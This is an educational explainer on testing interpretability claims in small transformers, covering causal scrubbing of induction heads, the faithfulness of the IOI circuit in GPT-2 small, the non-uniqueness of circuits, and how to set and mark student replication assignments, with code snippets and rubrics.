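To choose these tokens, they compared two simple predictors. One used only how often token B follows token A in general. The other also raised B's log-odds each time B had followed A earlier in the same text, and lowered them each time another token had. They listed a token if the second predictor was better, by at least a small margin, at predicting what came after it.

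On this text, the intact model had a loss of 0.160. When both induction heads got their outputs from an unrelated text, the loss rose to 0.213. The score for a hypothesis is the share of this gap that it closes:

```
loss recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − intact loss)
               = (0.213 − scrubbed loss) / 0.053
```

A scrubbed loss of 0.194 gives (0.213 − 0.194) / 0.053, or about 36%. The hypothesis explains that share of what the induction heads contribute, not of the model's whole performance.

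### The textbook picture and its refinements

In the textbook account, an induction head takes its queries and values from the token embeddings and its keys from the previous-token head. The researchers tested the claims about queries, keys and values separately, then together. They also let the previous-token head use only the preceding token from the original text, and took its attention pattern from the other text.

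| Hypothesis | Values | Keys | Queries | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 90% | 79% | 51% | 35% |
| 1. Typical attention of all layer-0 heads | 97% | 86% | 76% | 62% |
| 2. Last three tokens for queries and keys | 97% | 91% | 87% | 76% |
| 3. Four layer-0 heads left intact | 97% | 97% | 98% | 91% |
| 4. Three of those heads simplified | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The textbook picture explains the values well but the queries poorly, so the circuit diagram is most accurate about what the heads copy. Anthropic's rhyme-matching head is similar in that all of its fuzziness is in the QK circuit, according to Transformer Circuits Thread.

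The joint score of 35% is close to the product of the separate scores (0.90 × 0.79 × 0.51 = 0.36). In every row of the table, the joint score is within two percentage points of the product. A student can use this to estimate how much several moderate errors together will lower the joint score, though the pattern may not hold for other models or metrics. When the researchers asked some people who had written the induction heads paper to guess the textbook scores, their guesses were also roughly right.

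The first refinement lets information through all the layer-0 heads. Many of these heads attend partly to the current token, which changes its representation in a predictable way, and the induction heads could have learned to use the changed version. The layer-0 attention patterns still come from the other text, so the induction heads can't benefit from attention patterns specific to this text. The joint score rises to 62%, but the explanation now involves every head in layer 0 instead of one.

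The second refinement lets queries and keys use the current token and the two before it. In a text about the Dursleys, "Dursley" splits into " D", "urs" and "ley". At a later "urs", the head can match both " D" and "urs" before it predicts "ley". This raises the joint score to 76%, but makes the account of what has to match less precise. Some induction heads in the much larger Qwen2.5-1.5B also match more than one token, according to Saanum.

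The third refinement leaves the previous-token head and heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 intact when they supply queries and keys. The last three often attend to every copy of the current token. For example, at " Democratic", head 0.2 attends to all earlier copies of that word. An attention pattern from another text would put its weight in the wrong places. Leaving the four heads intact brings the joint score to 91%, but it explains little about what they do, so the researchers weren't satisfied.

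The fourth refinement makes a more precise claim about 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. Positions don't enter the values in this model, so attending to an earlier copy of a token in layer 0 gives the same output as attending to the token itself. The researchers therefore split each head's output a into b, its output if it attended only to the current token, and a remainder:

```
a = b + (a − b)
```

They took b from the original text and the rest from the other text. Queries still scored 97%. Keys fell back to 91% because the previous-token head was no longer intact, which lowered the joint score to 86%. Despite the lower score, this explanation is better than the third refinement because it specifies what the three heads contribute.

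The study's introduction gives the final result as 89%, but the highest score in its main text is 86%. The higher figure comes from a fifth refinement, described in the appendix. The previous-token head sometimes attends elsewhere, for instance after "a", "an" or certain quotation marks, or when the current token is "to" or a full stop. The researchers therefore sorted positions into typical and atypical ones and took attention patterns only from positions of the same type. This raised the score for keys to 94% and the joint score to 89%.

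The results don't establish how wrong the textbook picture is. *Some common confusion about induction heads* calls it probably the best short description, but leaves open whether it is mostly true with some details missing or only a small part of what the heads do.

### Scoring each example separately

Loss recovered compares averages, so improvements on some texts can offset damage on others. In their path patching tests, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used a stricter measure, the average absolute change in loss on each token. When tested separately, the textbook claims scored 64% for values, 53% for keys and 49% for queries, compared with 28% when tested together.

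The drop for values, from 90% to 64%, is probably partly due to offsetting errors. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also used all tokens instead of a selected list, and the induction researchers say that using all tokens lowers their own scores. For keys, the later test was more lenient in one way, because it let the previous-token head read any earlier token.

The better measure depends on the question. Redwood's researchers preferred averages because they wanted to explain why a model performs well, and a per-example measure also requires explaining the model's random errors. Someone who wants to know when a model will fail needs the per-example measure.

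### The indirect object identification test

Variengien, a co-author of the IOI paper, applied causal scrubbing to its circuit on 100 prompts. Paths outside the circuit got their input from a prompt with the same template but different names.

| Test | Logit difference kept | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| MLPs free to act on every path | 50% | 57% |
| Only direct connections between heads in the circuit | 22% | 64% |

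The first version is the fairer test of the paper, because the paper left the MLPs unexplained. Only the attention heads in the circuit kept their original inputs, with queries, keys, values and positions treated separately, as in the published diagram. The logit difference fell to 1.85.

The second version also removed the paths between the circuit's heads that run through MLPs. It still allowed any path from the embeddings into the early parts of the circuit, such as the queries of the duplicate-token and induction heads at S2. The name movers got their keys and values through the first MLP at the two opening names. With these restrictions, the logit difference was only 0.83.

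The standard deviations measure the spread between prompts. With 100 prompts, the standard errors of the averages are about 6 percentage points, so both averages are clearly above zero and below 100%. If the values were normally distributed, the scrubbed model would rank the wrong name higher on roughly a fifth of prompts in the first test and more than a third in the second. Variengien lists the absolute standard deviation as 2.127 in both tests, which matches the first test's 57% but not the second's 64%, so one of the figures for the second test is probably a copying error.

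Variengien attributes the difference from the paper's 87% faithfulness score partly to resampling, which is more destructive here than using averages, and partly to the stricter treatment of paths.

The test was lenient in one respect. The replacement prompts had different names but, as described, still repeated one of them, so scrubbing couldn't remove the information that a name had repeated. A student could rerun the test with ABC prompts.

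Variengien concluded that the circuit is probably one of the best small sets of paths for explaining the behaviour, but that many other paths matter and have no short description. Variengien thought less of the explanation after the 50% result but did not strongly doubt the paper's claims. This seems reasonable for the claim that these heads are important. The circuit diagram is harder to defend as a full account of how the model arrives at "Mary", because half of the logit difference depends on paths that aren't in it.

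### How wrong hypotheses pass

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tests the method on small programs whose workings are already known. The method worked well on a program that adds four digits in a fixed order, where hypotheses with more of the order wrong generally got worse scores. Tests on other programs revealed two weaknesses.

One is cancellation. Suppose a model has to add up a list of numbers whose last entry is always +1 or −1, but its answer is always 2 too high. Its average error is 2. A student wrongly claims that the last entry doesn't matter, so the test replaces it at random:

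| Last entry | Replacement | Share of cases | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 25% | 4 |
| Either | The same | 50% | 2 |

The average error is still 2. Shuffled labels give an error of 6, so the false hypothesis recovers (6 − 2) / (6 − 2), or 100%. Checking individual examples reveals the problem, because the error changes by 2 in half of them.

The other weakness is that the test can't fill in details a hypothesis leaves vague. If a student claims only that part of a model sorts a list, the test can't show which sorting method it uses. It also can't separate two features that always occur together in the data, such as "the first name" and "the name that doesn't repeat" in a set of ABBA prompts.

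Scores can exceed 100% when a hypothesis leaves out something that hurts the model's performance. Redwood Research gives the negative name movers as an example. These heads lower the logit of "Mary", so giving them input from a prompt with other names would probably raise the logit difference and make an incomplete circuit look better.

A false hypothesis can even beat the real model by a wide margin. In an example from the *Causal scrubbing* appendix, a model plays a game where it guesses an unpredictable bit in each round. A right answer scores 2 points in easy rounds and 10 in hard ones, a wrong answer scores −1 and −20 respectively, and "I don't know" always scores 0. The model guesses in easy rounds and answers "I don't know" in hard ones, so it averages 0.25 points per round if the two kinds are equally common.

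Now suppose someone claims that the model can identify the answer in hard rounds. The test then replaces half of the hard rounds with easy rounds in which the model happened to output that answer. The model's score in hard rounds rises from 0 to 5, and its overall average rises to about 2.6. The added right answers come from the replacement rounds, which were chosen using the hypothesis.

The baseline can also make a high percentage misleading. The appendix defines loss recovered with the shuffled-label loss as the baseline, and that loss can be very high for a confident model. In the parentheses study, one hypothesis recovered 72% but had a loss of 1.22. Always giving the same probability, based on how often the parentheses balance, would have produced a loss of 0.573.

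The induction study uses a stricter baseline of 0.213, although the appendix says both studies use shuffled labels as the baseline. If shuffled labels gave a loss of 5 in the induction study, scrubbing the induction heads completely would count as recovering 99%, so even the claim that the heads do nothing would look almost perfect. Students should therefore report the losses and a simple comparison, such as a constant guess, next to the percentage.

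One proposed remedy is to let an opponent add claims to a hypothesis and see whether the score changes sharply. In the hard rounds of the guessing game, an opponent could add that the model passes, and the inflated score would disappear. Another approach is to test for expected changes as well as invariances. In causal abstraction, a theory that *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) generalises, researchers can swap in a value that should change the answer and check that the answer changes as predicted.

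### What a middling score means

In a comment on the announcement, Nanda worried that the method "sets the bar too high" for what counts as a real circuit. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's creators, replied to this kind of objection that scrubbing only tests a prediction the hypothesis already implies. If some activations are irrelevant, swapping them shouldn't matter. Passing is weak evidence because a false hypothesis can imply a true prediction, but a failed prediction means the hypothesis is wrong somewhere.

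That argument shows that an explanation is incomplete, but not how much the missing part matters. A few months after publication, Shlegeris admitted that it was a mistake to think the percentages were easy to interpret. Shlegeris would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95%, but didn't know whether lower scores meant "partly right" or "useless", and proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as predicting inputs on which the model fails.

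Shlegeris later wrote that these results helped persuade Redwood to stop working on interpretability. He added that few researchers had adopted causal scrubbing, partly because it makes explanations look bad. Another commenter pointed out that the method had worked reasonably well on very small models, including one that does modular arithmetic.

### Causal scrubbing as an exercise

The full algorithm is awkward for a class because the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation. The version with two texts takes only a few forward passes. This code tests the textbook picture on ARENA's two-layer model, where 0.7 is the previous-token head and 1.4 and 1.10 are the induction heads:

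```
torch.set_grad_enabled(False)
model.set_use_split_qkv_input(True)
_, a = model.run_with_cache(text)
_, b = model.run_with_cache(other)        # same length, unrelated
emb_a, emb_b = a["hook_embed"], b["hook_embed"]
layer0_b = b["blocks.0.hook_attn_out"]
prev = lambda c: c["blocks.0.attn.hook_z"][:, :, 7] @ model.W_O[0, 7]

def loss(inputs):
    def patch(x, hook):                   # [batch, pos, head, d_model]
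        x[:, :, [4, 10]] = inputs[hook.name[-7]][:, :, None]
        return x
    return model.run_with_hooks(text, return_type="loss", fwd_hooks=[
        (f"blocks.1.hook_{c}_input", patch) for c in inputs]).item()

textbook = {"q": emb_a + layer0_b,
            "k": emb_b + layer0_b - prev(b) + prev(a),
            "v": emb_a + layer0_b}
intact   = loss({})
baseline = loss({c: emb_b + layer0_b for c in "qkv"})
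recovered = (baseline - loss(textbook)) / (baseline - intact)
```

To test one claim alone, the student passes only that entry, such as `{"v": textbook["v"]}`. The previous-token head can read any earlier token here, as in the later study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, so the score for keys isn't directly comparable with Redwood's 79%. As a check, the student can replace all three inputs with `emb_a + a["blocks.0.hook_attn_out"]`, which should reproduce the intact loss.

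The choice of `other` matters because if both texts are repeated random blocks of the same length, their induction stripes are in the same place. A student could then take the queries and keys entirely from `other` and still get almost perfect copying, which would seem to show that neither matters. Using an ordinary passage or random tokens without repeats as `other` avoids this.

Replacing the inputs of any two heads may raise the loss, so the baseline needs a control too. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) recommends held-out controls to separate a repeatable effect from arbitrary disruption. A student could scrub two other layer-1 heads and repeat both measurements on new passages.

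In describing how the ARENA exercises came about, McDougall explains why they leave out causal tracing, a related method that adds noise to a model's input and restores clean activations to find where information flows. It was a less active research area, and it seemed unsatisfying to implement because it requires carefully following an exact algorithm but contains few distinct ideas. The obvious model to use was Redwood's parentheses checker, but the published work on it was very long and depended on details of that one model. These reasons fit causal scrubbing better, since Redwood used that method on the parentheses checker, so McDougall may have mixed up the two names.

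## Other tests of how complete the circuits are

The published circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) kept 87% of the model's logit difference in the paper's own test and 50% under causal scrubbing. Part of that gap comes from how each test replaces activations, and smaller differences in procedure can change the score by about as much.

### The score depends on the test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had ablated their models in the same way. They then repeated the faithfulness test on the IOI circuit with different settings:

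| Change to the original test | Score |
|---|---|
| Cut every connection outside the circuit, instead of every head | Much higher |
| Take replacement values from single ABC prompts, instead of averages | Lower |
| Ignore the circuit's token positions | Lower |
| Average over more ABC prompts | Higher |
| Use only BABA prompts, instead of only ABBA | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

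Some combinations scored above 100% and others below 0%. The test that cut connections and distinguished between token positions had a median well over 100%. This is a problem for the published circuit because Miller and colleagues consider that test the closest match to what the paper proposed. One possible cause is weaker copy suppression. The published diagram has no connection from head 9.9 to head 10.7, so the test cuts that connection in the model, and head 10.7 may then suppress "Mary" less than in the full model.

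The score also varied widely between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. Scores that high can occur when the model's own logit difference is close to zero.

The replacement values partly determine which task the circuit has to perform. When they are averages over ABC prompts, the circuit only has to choose between names, but when they are zeros, it also needs the heads that predict that the next word should be a name.

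The target score affects the size of the circuit too. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares two models on IOI, one with standard training and one trained to withstand adversarial inputs. Each has 32,491 connections between its components. The table shows the smallest circuit, among the sizes tested, that reached each level of faithfulness:

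| Faithfulness | Standard model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The standard model has the smaller circuit at 70%, but at 95% it needs about half of its connections, eight times as many as the other model does.

These tests answer different questions, so there is no reason to expect them to give the same number. Miller and colleagues recommend matching the test to the claim. A circuit defined by its connections needs a test that cuts connections, and one defined at particular positions needs a test that distinguishes between those positions. This advice settles only some of the choices. For others, such as how many ABC prompts to average over, a student can only state the setting and check whether the conclusion still holds when it changes.

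### Circuits that miss the model's mistakes

GPT-2 small picks the wrong name on fewer than 1% of IOI prompts, so a circuit can match its average behaviour without reproducing its mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) therefore evaluated circuits separately on prompts the model got right and prompts it got wrong. They tested the published circuit and three found by automatic methods, replacing everything outside each circuit with averages over ABC prompts. They measured how often each circuit chose the same name as the model on the 884 prompts out of 100,000 that the model got wrong, and on 10,000 that the model got right.

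| Circuit | Agrees when the model is right | Agrees when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Published circuit, 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, 402 connections | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 connections | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | 99.1% | 41.7% |

The published circuit reproduces 15% of the model's errors and gives the right name on the other 85%. Choosing between the two names at random would reproduce half of the errors. The circuit still looks excellent on average, with a faithfulness score of 0.956, where 1 means it matches the model.

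In many of its errors, the model only slightly prefers the wrong answer, so a small difference between the circuit and the model could reverse the result. To test whether this explains why the circuit agrees with the model less often on errors, Zhang and colleagues paired errors with correct prompts on which the model's preference was equally weak. The published circuit still agreed with the model on 94.9% of the correct prompts and 14.8% of the errors, so weak preferences explain little of the difference.

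They then tried to repair the circuit with 63 additions, each a head at a particular position, selected by a search through 3,574 candidates. On 26,000 new prompts, which included 225 errors, the repaired circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%. Agreement on correct prompts fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. Adding random heads in a similar arrangement reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors, so the improvement depended on which heads they added. Raising the repeated name's logit reproduced 20%.

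The repair brought back 137 errors, and Zhang and colleagues identified two causes. The more common one involves the object in the sentence. In "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the right answer is "Sara", but the model ranks "Courtney" higher. Information about the object changes the S-inhibition heads' output, and the name movers then attend more to the repeated name. When the researchers patched the changed S-inhibition signal into the name movers' queries, the original circuit made 120 of the 137 errors. Replacing the object's contribution with that of "snack" corrected 107 of the errors in the repaired circuit.

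The other cause is in layer 0. Five heads there change how the model represents the correct name, and this alters the keys that the name movers read. Patching those keys into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the errors.

The published circuit explains the model's successes much better than its failures. In their defence, Wang and colleagues set out to explain how the model usually gets the answer right, and its errors, on less than 1% of prompts, can barely affect an average. The repair supports part of their account, because most of the recovered errors pass through the S-inhibition heads and name movers they identified. But the repaired circuit has 89 head-and-position pairs instead of 26 and still misses a quarter of the errors.

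A student who wants to report both agreement figures needs many prompts, because at this error rate 1,000 prompts contain about nine errors, which is too few for a useful percentage. A set of 10,000 contains about 90.

### More than one explanation can pass

A circuit that reproduces all of a model's answers might not be the only one that can. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

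Researchers ran every subset of a tiny network as if it were a complete network and found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer. They then tried to explain each circuit by assigning its neurons to logic gates, such as AND and OR. On average, about 536 assignments fitted each circuit's activations, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations of the network.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for each one inside the network. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, in a total of 159 ways. Each match passed a test that swaps internal values between inputs and checks that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the choice to one either.

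The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. It fell when one network had to compute several functions at once, up to four. This drop is mildly encouraging for language models, which use the same components for many tasks.

These networks are very different from GPT-2, and XOR has only four possible inputs, so it rules out few explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not occur in large language models, but argue that someone would have to show why it disappears. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, they found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers.

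The more practical reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. Merullo and colleagues used the account of the inhibition heads to make GPT-2 Medium much more accurate on the coloured-objects task, and that result holds even if another description fits the same heads. But it is not enough to establish which algorithm the model really uses.

### Three heads or twenty-six

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that three attention heads are enough for IOI in GPT-2 small. Its test measures something different from the one used for the published circuit of 26 heads, so the two results need not contradict each other.

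The test starts with two prompts that differ only in the repeated name, such as the Mary and John sentence and its S2-flipped version. The model runs on the first prompt, but at the last token the outputs of a few chosen heads are replaced with their outputs from the second prompt. The swap succeeds if the model now prefers the second prompt's answer, "John". The circuit size is the smallest number of heads for which the swap succeeds on more than 90% of prompt pairs.

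In GPT-2 small, no single head succeeded on more than 7.3% of the 2,048 prompt pairs, and no two heads succeeded on more than 46.6%. The smallest set that passed contained three of the four S-inhibition heads.

The rest of the model keeps running during this test. The name movers still copy a name, but the swapped signal makes them copy the other one. The heads that detect the repeated name have already run in the twin's run, and the test never swaps their outputs at S2. Most of the information about the repeated name therefore passes through just three heads, but those heads could not produce "Mary" alone. Wang and colleagues' 26 heads have to do the task with the outputs of all other heads replaced by averages, so they need to include both the detection and the copying.

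The two results support each other, because Wang and colleagues almost completely reversed the logit difference by patching in all four S-inhibition heads from S2-flipped prompts.

Students can run the three-head test with the variables from the circuit code:

```
import itertools

flipped = ioi.clone()
flipped[:, 10] = io                       # the other name at S2
_, twin = model.run_with_cache(flipped, names_filter=is_z)

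def success(heads):
    def swap(z, hook):                    # [batch, pos, head, d_head]
        for layer, head in heads:
            if layer == hook.layer():
                z[:, -1, head] = twin[hook.name][:, -1, head]
        return z
    end = model.run_with_hooks(ioi, fwd_hooks=[(is_z, swap)])[:, -1]
    rows = torch.arange(len(end))
    return (end[rows, s] > end[rows, io]).float().mean().item()

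for trio in itertools.combinations([(7,3), (7,9), (8,6), (8,10)], 3):
    print(trio, success(trio))
```

A measured success rate just above 90% may hide a true rate below it. When He and colleagues estimated success rates from 100 prompts and looked for any set that passed, they accepted 38% of claims that were false by half a percentage point. With 2,000 prompts, they still accepted 16%. Trying many sets makes these errors more likely because the best score is partly due to luck.

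They ran the same test on five models with GPT-2 small's architecture that other researchers had trained from scratch. In each, exactly one pair of heads passed at 90%, although all six models were about equally accurate, at 98.9% to 99.8%. The five models differ from each other only in random seed, but they differ from GPT-2 small in training data and in how they scale attention scores. The change from three heads to two may therefore not be due to chance in training.

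Ten training runs of Pythia-160m are better evidence that chance matters, because they use the same recipe with different seeds. Their accuracy ranged from 91% to 99%. One head was enough in two runs, two heads in four, and three heads in three. In the remaining run, the smallest set found had five heads. Swapping the best single head changed the answer 99.4% of the time in one run but only 23.6% of the time in another.

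The runs may share an algorithm but divide the same signal among different numbers of heads. The test can't confirm or rule this out, because it counts heads but doesn't examine their outputs. Either way, the number of heads in one trained model's circuit doesn't reliably predict the number in another's.

### The published circuit as an answer key

Researchers now use IOI to compare automatic methods for finding circuits. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which includes IOI as one of four tasks. The benchmark measures how faithful a method's circuits are at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, rather than whether the method finds the 26 published heads. The area under the resulting curve measures how well the circuits do the task. The benchmark also reports the area between the curve and 1, which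 measures how far the circuits' behavior is from the model's, so lower is better.

On the second score, random circuits in GPT-2 small got 0.75 on IOI, and patching each connection directly got 0.02, the best result. Mueller and colleagues also trained a separate model to perform IOI with a circuit they had chosen in advance, so they could check which connections each method found. Here a score of 1 means a method ranks every real connection above all the others. The best method got 0.81, a random ranking got 0.44, and patching each connection got 0.28. They suggest that patching may have scored poorly because they ran it on fewer examples. Still, a method that finds very faithful circuits in one model can do badly at finding the known connections in another.

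Other work does treat the published circuit as the correct answer. In *IBCircuit*, Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025) test their method by counting a head as a correct find if it belongs to the published circuit and as a mistake if it doesn't, as Conmy and colleagues did in an earlier study.

This scoring assumes that the published list contains every relevant head and no irrelevant ones, and both assumptions are doubtful. A method would score lower for finding head 11.6, which Ahmad and colleagues found responding to changes in the name movers, or for finding any head in the repair that isn't among the 26. It would also score lower for leaving out 9.0 and 11.9, even though removing them changed the circuit's score by only 1%.

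The scoring also assumes that the new method and the original study should find the same circuit even if they ablate the model differently. Miller and colleagues give a counterexample using a tiny transformer built from a known program. The program reads a string of letters and reports, at each position, what share of the letters so far are x's. One connection carries only the position of each letter, which is the same for every string. Replacing its value with one from another string changes nothing, but replacing it with zero breaks the program. An earlier comparison had graded three methods that used values from other strings against an answer key based on zeros, and all three seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues used a matching key and adapted two of the methods to test connections, as the third already did. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly.

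Agreement with the published circuit is still worth reporting. Wang and colleagues found that circuit by hand, with several kinds of experiment, so a new method that ranks the same heads highly is probably detecting something real. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because either the method or the published list of heads could be wrong. Bian and colleagues also report how well their circuits perform at each size, a measure that doesn't depend on that list.

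### What a student can claim

A student whose replication matches the published results has good evidence that these heads matter and that, together with the MLPs, they account for most of the model's average preference for the right name. "The IOI circuit" is a convenient name, but it shouldn't imply that no other circuit would pass. "GPT-2 small" is safer than "language models", and "explains 87% of the behaviour" is wrong, because the 87% is a share of an average logit difference under one kind of ablation. With the published figures filled in, a student could defend this wording:

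On prompts from the paper's 15 templates, GPT-2 small kept 87% of its average logit difference when we replaced the outputs of all heads outside the published circuit with their averages over ABC prompts. We kept the circuit's 26 heads only at their listed positions and left every MLP running. The circuit predicted the same name as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15% of those it got wrong. Our patching results support the roles the paper describes for the name movers and S-inhibition heads. We did not test whether another set of heads would perform as well.

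## Setting and marking the assignments

Students rarely write a claim that careful unless the assignment requires it and they have enough time. A teacher therefore has to decide how much of the material to keep, what students hand in, and how to mark it now that AI assistants can reproduce parts of the published circuit.

### Order, hours and hardware

ARENA in 12 Weeks, the unofficial companion course, covers induction heads in week 3, IOI in week 5 and small models trained on single tasks in week 6. According to its *How the course works*, students form groups of two or three and work without teaching assistants. They read the explainer alone, then meet for three to four hours a week around one shared screen and take turns typing. The reading for the induction week takes 45 to 60 minutes.

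The plan below uses sessions of the same length, so it needs 21 to 28 hours plus reading. The amount that fits into each session is an estimate.

| Session | Work | If time is short |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attention patterns and induction scores | Keep |
| 2 | A B C A by hand, then ablating 0.7, 1.4 and 1.10 | Drop composition scores |
| 3 | IOI prompts, logit difference, direct logit attribution | Supply the attribution code |
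| 4 | Activation patching and a short report | Keep |
| 5 | Path patching | Teach only the route from a head to the logits |
| 6 | The 26-head circuit, faithfulness and self-repair | Cut first, and hand out the results |
| 7 | A task with no published answer | Keep |

Session 6 is the best one to cut because much of the work is copying published head numbers into a mask. The companion course also cuts it, along with path patching and the attribution exercises. The course also postpones ablation in the induction week, which is harder to defend because students who skip ablation never test whether the induction heads they found affect the model's predictions. Ablating one head in the two-layer model takes only a few lines of code.

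A free Colab session with a T4 GPU is enough for the core work. If it runs out of memory, students should reduce the number of prompts before changing anything else. ARENA updates its notebooks, so each group should record which version it started from.

### Turning a replication into exercises

McDougall bases ARENA exercises on existing code, such as Nanda's demo notebook. McDougall first replicates the main results in a notebook, writing explanations of anything that was unclear. These explanations later become the text between the exercises. Almost all the code goes into short, heavily annotated functions, which are easier to turn into separate tasks.

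On the second pass, McDougall decides what each exercise should teach by asking what he needed to know to write that piece of code for the replication. Anything that held up the replication is likely to become a hint. Each section opens with a few learning objectives and ideally ends with a plot or some model output, which is more satisfying than a passed test.

Path patching shows why the second pass matters. McDougall wrote several variants of the method to reproduce the paper's minimality chart and combined them in one function, and some became complicated. So he made the first exercise the simplest variant, which patches the path from a head to the final residual stream. Students learn to freeze the other heads before they also have to record a receiver's input and patch it into another run.

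The hints reflect where one experienced researcher got stuck, but beginners may get stuck elsewhere. Teachers can add hints from their own students' questions.

### What existing assignments require

For the IOI week of the companion course, students submit a report on a single activation patch. As set out in *Finding circuits in language models*, it contains:

- the prompts, the model checkpoint and the metric
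- one heatmap and one result for an attention head
- the clean, corrupted and patched values, and the direction of the patch
- a conclusion limited to the tested site, prompts and metric, with one reason it might not hold more broadly

A marker can recalculate the recovery from the three values. For the last item, students must think about the limits of a result they have just produced.

Stanford's CS 221M gives students more freedom. Under its *Final Project Description*, groups of two or three choose any interpretability paper from the past five years and explain one key experiment. Each group gets a mentor. By week 7 they need code that recreates one figure, and classmates review this work. In week 10 they present a poster and answer instructors' questions. Staff grade the project on whether the group replicated the figure and whether another student could follow the explanation.

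Those criteria reward clear teaching, but a group can meet both without asking whether the figure supports the paper's claim. According to the description, most interpretability projects already have public code, so reproducing a paper's figure is weak evidence of understanding. The poster session is a better place to test understanding, for example by asking what the plot would look like if the paper were wrong.

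ARENA's full replication is the most technically demanding assignment. Students build the path patching functions, assemble the circuit and reproduce the minimality chart. They get plenty of practice with hooks and tensor shapes, and they can check their results against published numbers. Because the results are already published, a correct chart doesn't show that students could have found the circuit themselves.

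The one-patch report is the best of these for a first course because it is short and every part is relevant to a claim. Replicating a figure suits a longer project, and the full replication suits students who want to do this kind of research.

### Marking code and claims separately

Working code and a justified conclusion should get separate marks, so that a polished notebook can't make up for a claim its results don't support. These criteria suit the one-patch report:

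| Part | The code works | The claim is justified |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Names are single tokens and positions line up | The pair isolates the information in the claim |
| Patch | Cells with known values come out as 0 or 1 | The student reports the direction and all three values |
| Result | The recovery matches the three values | The student checks both names' logits and the spread across prompts |
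| Control | Patching a run with its own values changes nothing | An unrelated head has a much smaller effect |
| Conclusion | The numbers match the notebook | The wording names the site, prompts and metric |

Suppose the clean value is 3.5, the corrupted value is −3.5, and patching head 7.9 gives −1.4, for a recovery of 0.30. A student can then write that restoring 7.9's output at END closed 30% of the gap on these prompts. This doesn't show that the head carries 30% of the repeat signal, because the effects of separate patches aren't necessarily additive. A student who finds no effect should be able to get full marks if they include good controls and say what the test could have missed.

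For the first row, a marker can use three requirements from CS 221M's *designing counterfactuals for causal abstraction*. This lecture uses the IOI task as an example, although the public schedule doesn't list it. The two prompts must differ in the variable under test, swapping that variable must change the predicted answer, and no other swap should predict the same change. Applied to the position signal, the requirements give:

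| Change to the Mary and John sentence | Signal differs | Swap changes the answer | Rules out other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| New names, same pattern | No | No | No |
| Flip S2 | Yes | Yes | No, because the repeated name differs too |
| Reverse the opening | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Reversing the opening meets all three because it leaves the repeated name and the answer unchanged.

Claims about what a head does in general need evidence from more than one task. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, an AI research agent ran experiments on head 9.9 and concluded that it was specialised for human names. But the paper also lists 9.9 among the heads that copy capital letters, such as the final "O" of "CEO", when GPT-2 small completes acronyms. A student who wrote the agent's conclusion should lose marks for it, even if every experiment ran correctly.

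Markers shouldn't treat published labels as beyond question either. An earlier study called head 2.6 of Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but *Pitfalls* checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases. A student who disputes a label with evidence like this deserves credit.

### What AI assistants can recite

The same researchers asked two language models to describe the IOI circuit from memory, giving them only its name and an example sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 named all 16 published heads in five of the seven classes, and its two mistakes were among the duplicate-token heads described earlier.

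GPT-5 did much worse. It named ten heads and put seven in the right class. It left out name mover 10.0, labeled 0.1 and 0.10 as previous-token heads, and listed 7.6, which isn't in the circuit, as an S-inhibition head. It described 10.7 as lowering the repeated name's score, when it mainly lowers the correct name's. It also credited the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research.

A diagram based on GPT-5's answer would therefore get a poor mark, while one based on Claude's could pass. Both models are from 2025, and Claude had no web access in this test. A student whose assistant can search the web can copy the published table, so a correct diagram no longer shows that the student found the circuit.

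Recitation is also hard to spot. When Claude analysed the heads as a research agent, it didn't mention that it recognised the task. It mostly avoided the paper's terms and still made errors in its descriptions, so original wording and a few mistakes are not good evidence of independent work.

The researchers tested how much Claude relied on its experiments by mixing shuffled values into the results. Its accuracy fell substantially only when more than 70% of the mixture was shuffled, so memory alone couldn't explain its performance. A teacher could adapt this test by giving students patching results with some head numbers swapped, after warning them that some plots have been altered. If a student describes the published circuit instead of the one in the plot, they are probably reciting from memory.

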